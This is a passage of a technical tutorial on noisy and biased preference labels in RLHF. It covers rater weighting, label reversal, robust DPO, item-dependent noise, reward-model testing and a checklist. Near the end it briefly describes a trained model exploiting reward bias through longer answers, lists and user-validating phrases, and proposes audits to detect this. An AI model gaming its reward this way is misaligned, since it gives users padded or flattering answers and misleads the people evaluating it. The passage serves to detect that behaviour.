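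Errors in the accuracy estimates carry over to the weights. A rater who gets 18 of 20 anchors right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to almost 99%, so the right weight could be between 0.8 and more than 4. A perfect score would give an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's record prevents this, and gives a rater who gets all 20 right a weight of 3.0.

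Many comparisons have only one label, so there are no votes to add up. A developer can still multiply each label's term in the training loss by the rater's weight. This makes some raters count more than others but doesn't correct their mistakes, and it has no effect if all raters are equally accurate. Putting each rater's accuracy into the flip model also corrects for random mistakes.

Weighting helps most when raters differ widely in accuracy. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (*Crowd-PrefRL*, 2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. Weights estimated from agreement among raters beat a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was mostly under four percentage points and was larger in crowds where accuracy varied more. The method requires every rater to judge every pair.

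Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer raters. If 10 of 100 raters are right 90% of the time and the other 90 are right 55% of the time, those 10 hold 55% of the total weight. Any taste they share, such as a liking for neat formatting, then has more influence than it would in an unweighted vote.

### Dropping and reversing

Dropping a rater means setting their weight to zero. This loses nothing if the rater is guessing, and it saves the cost of more labels. But dropping everyone below 60% would discard the 11 weak raters who together outweigh an expert. On questions of opinion, it would also make the sample less representative.

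The same formula gives a rater who is right 20% of the time a weight of −1.4, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B. Reversing votes this way makes sense for someone who misread the scale. Three or fewer correct answers on 20 anchors would be good evidence of a misreading, since a guesser does that badly only about once in 780 tests. Among 1,000 guessers, one or two would still score that low, so the developer should repeat the test or ask the rater how they read the scale.

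A low agreement score does not by itself justify reversing an annotator's labels, because the annotator may be an expert who disagrees with a biased crowd.

Developers can also reverse individual labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, each in a different random order. On about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average favored the answer the rater had rejected. In one such pair, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice about studying for a test.

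A reward model trained only on the 20% of labels that the ten models found least plausible did worse than chance. When the researchers reversed those labels, the same pairs were about as useful as ordinary data. They then trained language models with and without label reversal and had GPT-4 compare the results on 100 harmful prompts and 100 requests for help. The models trained with reversal won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on the harmful prompts, and won 20 and lost 20 on the requests for help.

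The ten models all learned from the same labels, so they share any bias that most of the raters had. If most raters like long answers, an expert's vote for a short one looks like a mistake, and this method would reverse that vote.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

*Crowd-PrefRL* also shows how a minority can look like noise. Its weights come from the same relationship as the three-rater calculation, in which two raters' agreement minus their disagreement equals the product of their edges. These products form a table with a row and a column for each rater, and the table's leading eigenvector (its main pattern) gives every rater's edge up to a common scale.

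Chhan and colleagues applied this to 15 simulated raters who compared clips of a hopping robot. The eleven who preferred faster forward movement got positive weights, and the four who preferred higher jumps got negative ones. A developer who read these weights as measures of reliability would mistake the four for adversaries and might drop them or reverse their labels, even though they had reported their preferences accurately.

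In a larger crowd, with 110 raters in one group and 40 in the other, a standard clustering method found both groups from the weights alone. The researchers then combined the votes within each group. About 1% of the resulting labels were wrong for the minority and 0% for the majority, so a developer could train a good reward model for each group.

The researchers could no longer tell the groups apart when they used clips from later in the robot's training. By then, clips with faster movement also had higher jumps, so everyone preferred the same ones. A developer can therefore miss a minority entirely if the comparisons don't include pairs the groups disagree on.

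Eleven raters who judge by length and four experts could produce the same split as the robot's two audiences. Clustering would show that the raters disagree systematically, but identifying which group tracks quality would require anchors. Until then, training a separate reward for each group at least preserves the experts' signal, whereas reversing their labels would train the model against their judgment.

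Separate rewards suit groups that differ in taste and are large enough to train on. They also divide the data, so a reward trained on a minority of 40 out of 150 raters has nearly twice the random error it would have with all 150. For a question with a right answer, such as a drug dose, a developer should keep only the reward that tracks that answer, since giving each group its preferred dose would be dangerous.

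### How much random noise matters

Random label errors do little damage until they become very common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's labels as correct, added errors to them, and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time.

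*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theory that fits this pattern. It analyzes a model after limited training, when labels flip at random with probability ε. If good and bad answers are far apart in the model's internal representation, the error rate stays near zero until ε is close to one half. If they are close together, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

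| Labels flipped at random | Equivalent informed share | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

The middle column treats each flip rate as a mix of informed raters and coin flippers. The rule is therefore the same as for Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, who needs about 1/α² orders to learn a share's value.

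Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average flip rate when each label has its own chance of being wrong. That seems right if those chances are unrelated to the answers. But suppose the longer answer is worse in 30% of comparisons, and every rater mislabels exactly those. The average error rate is only 30%, yet training on more labels raises the probability the model assigns to the longer answer being better.

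Gao and colleagues also tried discarding uncertain pairs. They kept only pairs on which the true reward implied at least 80% confidence. This removed more than half the data but improved results when errors fell mainly on close comparisons. It didn't help with random flips, which affect clear and close comparisons equally, and a 99% threshold left too little data. A developer without the true reward would have to estimate confidence from the noisy labels, and would probably see smaller gains.

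### What robust DPO corrects

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for random flips at a known rate. If $L(w,l)$ is DPO's loss for a label that prefers $w$ to $l$, robust DPO replaces it with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 0.2, each label counts 1.33 times as reported and −0.33 times in reverse. Suppose the correct label is A, so 80% of reports favor A and 20% favor B. The average weight on A is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, which is 1, and the average weight on B is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33, which is 0, so the flips cancel out on average.

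This correction adds variance. The bound on the trained model's error is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it is 1.7 times as large with 20% flips as with none, and 5 times as large with 40%.

Robust DPO can make a shared bias worse. In the worked example for FactorBT, 40% of judgments were informed and the better answer led by 1. If the other 60% are coin flips, this is equivalent to reversing 30% of labels, so the right flip rate is 0.3. The table applies that rate to both kinds of noise rater.

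| The other 60% of judgments | Gap from plain training | Gap from robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Favor length, and the better answer is shorter | −0.56 | −1.66 |

Robust DPO recovers the true gap exactly in the first row. In the second, it roughly triples the worse answer's lead. It assumes that noise has pulled the vote toward 50%, so it pushes the vote back away from 50%, even when the majority is wrong.

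### Errors that depend on the item

Several 2026 papers drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, a method for finding labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. They trained simulated robots and measured performance by the true reward. With 40% of labels wrong, a running robot scored about 309 if the errors were random but only 2 if they fell on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model to separate. On that task, RIME was the best method in only 6% of the noise settings, even though the other methods did nothing to remove noise.

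Errors that follow a pattern aren't always worse than random ones. An AI model judging a pole-balancing task was wrong 46% of the time, but the system trained on its judgments did far better than one trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents FA-DPO, a method that estimates a flip rate for each comparison from the answers' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the reward gap. When the predicted rate exceeds one half, training reverses the label. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a small model trained this way picked the better answer in 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 52% for plain DPO and 48% for robust DPO.

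The researchers simulated these flips with a formula of the same form as the one FA-DPO fits, which favors their method. FA-DPO also uses only the answers' average length and the size of the difference between their lengths, not which is longer. It can learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but not that they favor the longer answer.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead discard ratings that conflict with those of similar answers. On a safety dataset with simulated flips, this cut the reward model's squared error by 36%. They acknowledge that the method may work less well when noise resembles a consistent pattern in clean data, as a shared bias does. If 80% of raters approve of padded answers and the 20% who object are experts, a method that discards the least consistent fifth of ratings would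 tend to discard the experts' ratings.

### Testing the reward model

Developers often test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. If the same crowd labeled both sets, a model can score higher on the test by learning the crowd's bias. Suppose the crowd is the length-biased one from the worked example, and the longer answer is better in half of the comparisons.

| What the reward model prefers | Agrees with the crowd's held-out labels | Picks the better answer |
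|---|---|---|
| The better answer, always | 59% | 100% |
| The longer answer, always | 73% | 50% |

A developer who relied on the held-out labels would choose the second model. Wang and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. Ordinary training reached a higher peak than their corrected methods on HH-RLHF's original held-out labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. They attribute the difference to the model fitting noise.

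A better test uses either verifiable answers, such as programs that pass or fail, or labels from experts who haven't seen the crowd's choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels where raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer. The test pairs should exclude the anchors used to set raters' weights, since the weights already fit those anchors.

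The developer should report accuracy separately for pairs where the cue agrees with quality and pairs where the two conflict. If the longer answer is better in 80% of test pairs, a model that always picks the longer answer scores 80% overall but zero on the pairs where the shorter answer is better. A model that always picks the shorter answer would score 100% on those pairs and zero on the rest, so the developer needs both figures to catch overcorrection. With 100 pairs of each kind, each figure has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

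### Testing after optimization

A reward model's accuracy on existing pairs doesn't guarantee a good language model, because training can produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The table shows some of Xu and colleagues' results for a small model with 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped. An AI judge compared each trained model with its starting model.

| Method | Picks the better answer in clean pairs | Win rate after training |
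|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 62% | 55% |
| Plain DPO | 59% | 56% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 59% | 66% |
| FA-DPO | 70% | 67% |

Robust DPO was more accurate than plain DPO and label smoothing but had the lowest win rate of the four. A large improvement in the reward model can also have a small effect on the final model. When Pan and colleagues trained a language model with their improved reward model, the language model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

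The final comparison therefore needs experts to judge the trained model's answers against the starting model's without knowing which is which. An AI judge is a weaker check, since Jha found that such judges agree with crowd workers more often than with experts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that developers can also audit response style with reproducible measures of the text. A developer could track answer length, lists and phrases that validate the user during training. If these increase while the experts see no improvement, the model is probably exploiting a bias in the reward.

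### A checklist

The developer should set the test pairs aside before scoring anyone, so that they can't influence later decisions. A sign of failure at any step is a reason to fix that step before continuing.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the quality and check that it has a right answer | Experts who follow the same instructions disagree for good reasons |
| 2. Set aside test pairs with known answers, balanced by length | Always picking the longer answer scores well above 50% |
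| 3. Score raters on other anchors, then on new ones | High scorers fall back toward chance |
| 4. Look for groups among the raters | Low scorers consistently agree with one another |
| 5. Set weights, counting raters who follow one cue as a single rater | A few people hold most of the weight |
| 6. Drop or reverse raters only on evidence from anchors | The affected labels share a feature, such as favoring short answers |
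| 7. Train one reward model with the weights and one without | The weighted model agrees more with the crowd but does no better where cue and quality conflict |
| 8. Train the language model in stages, with blind expert comparisons at each | The reward keeps rising but the experts' ratings stall or fall |
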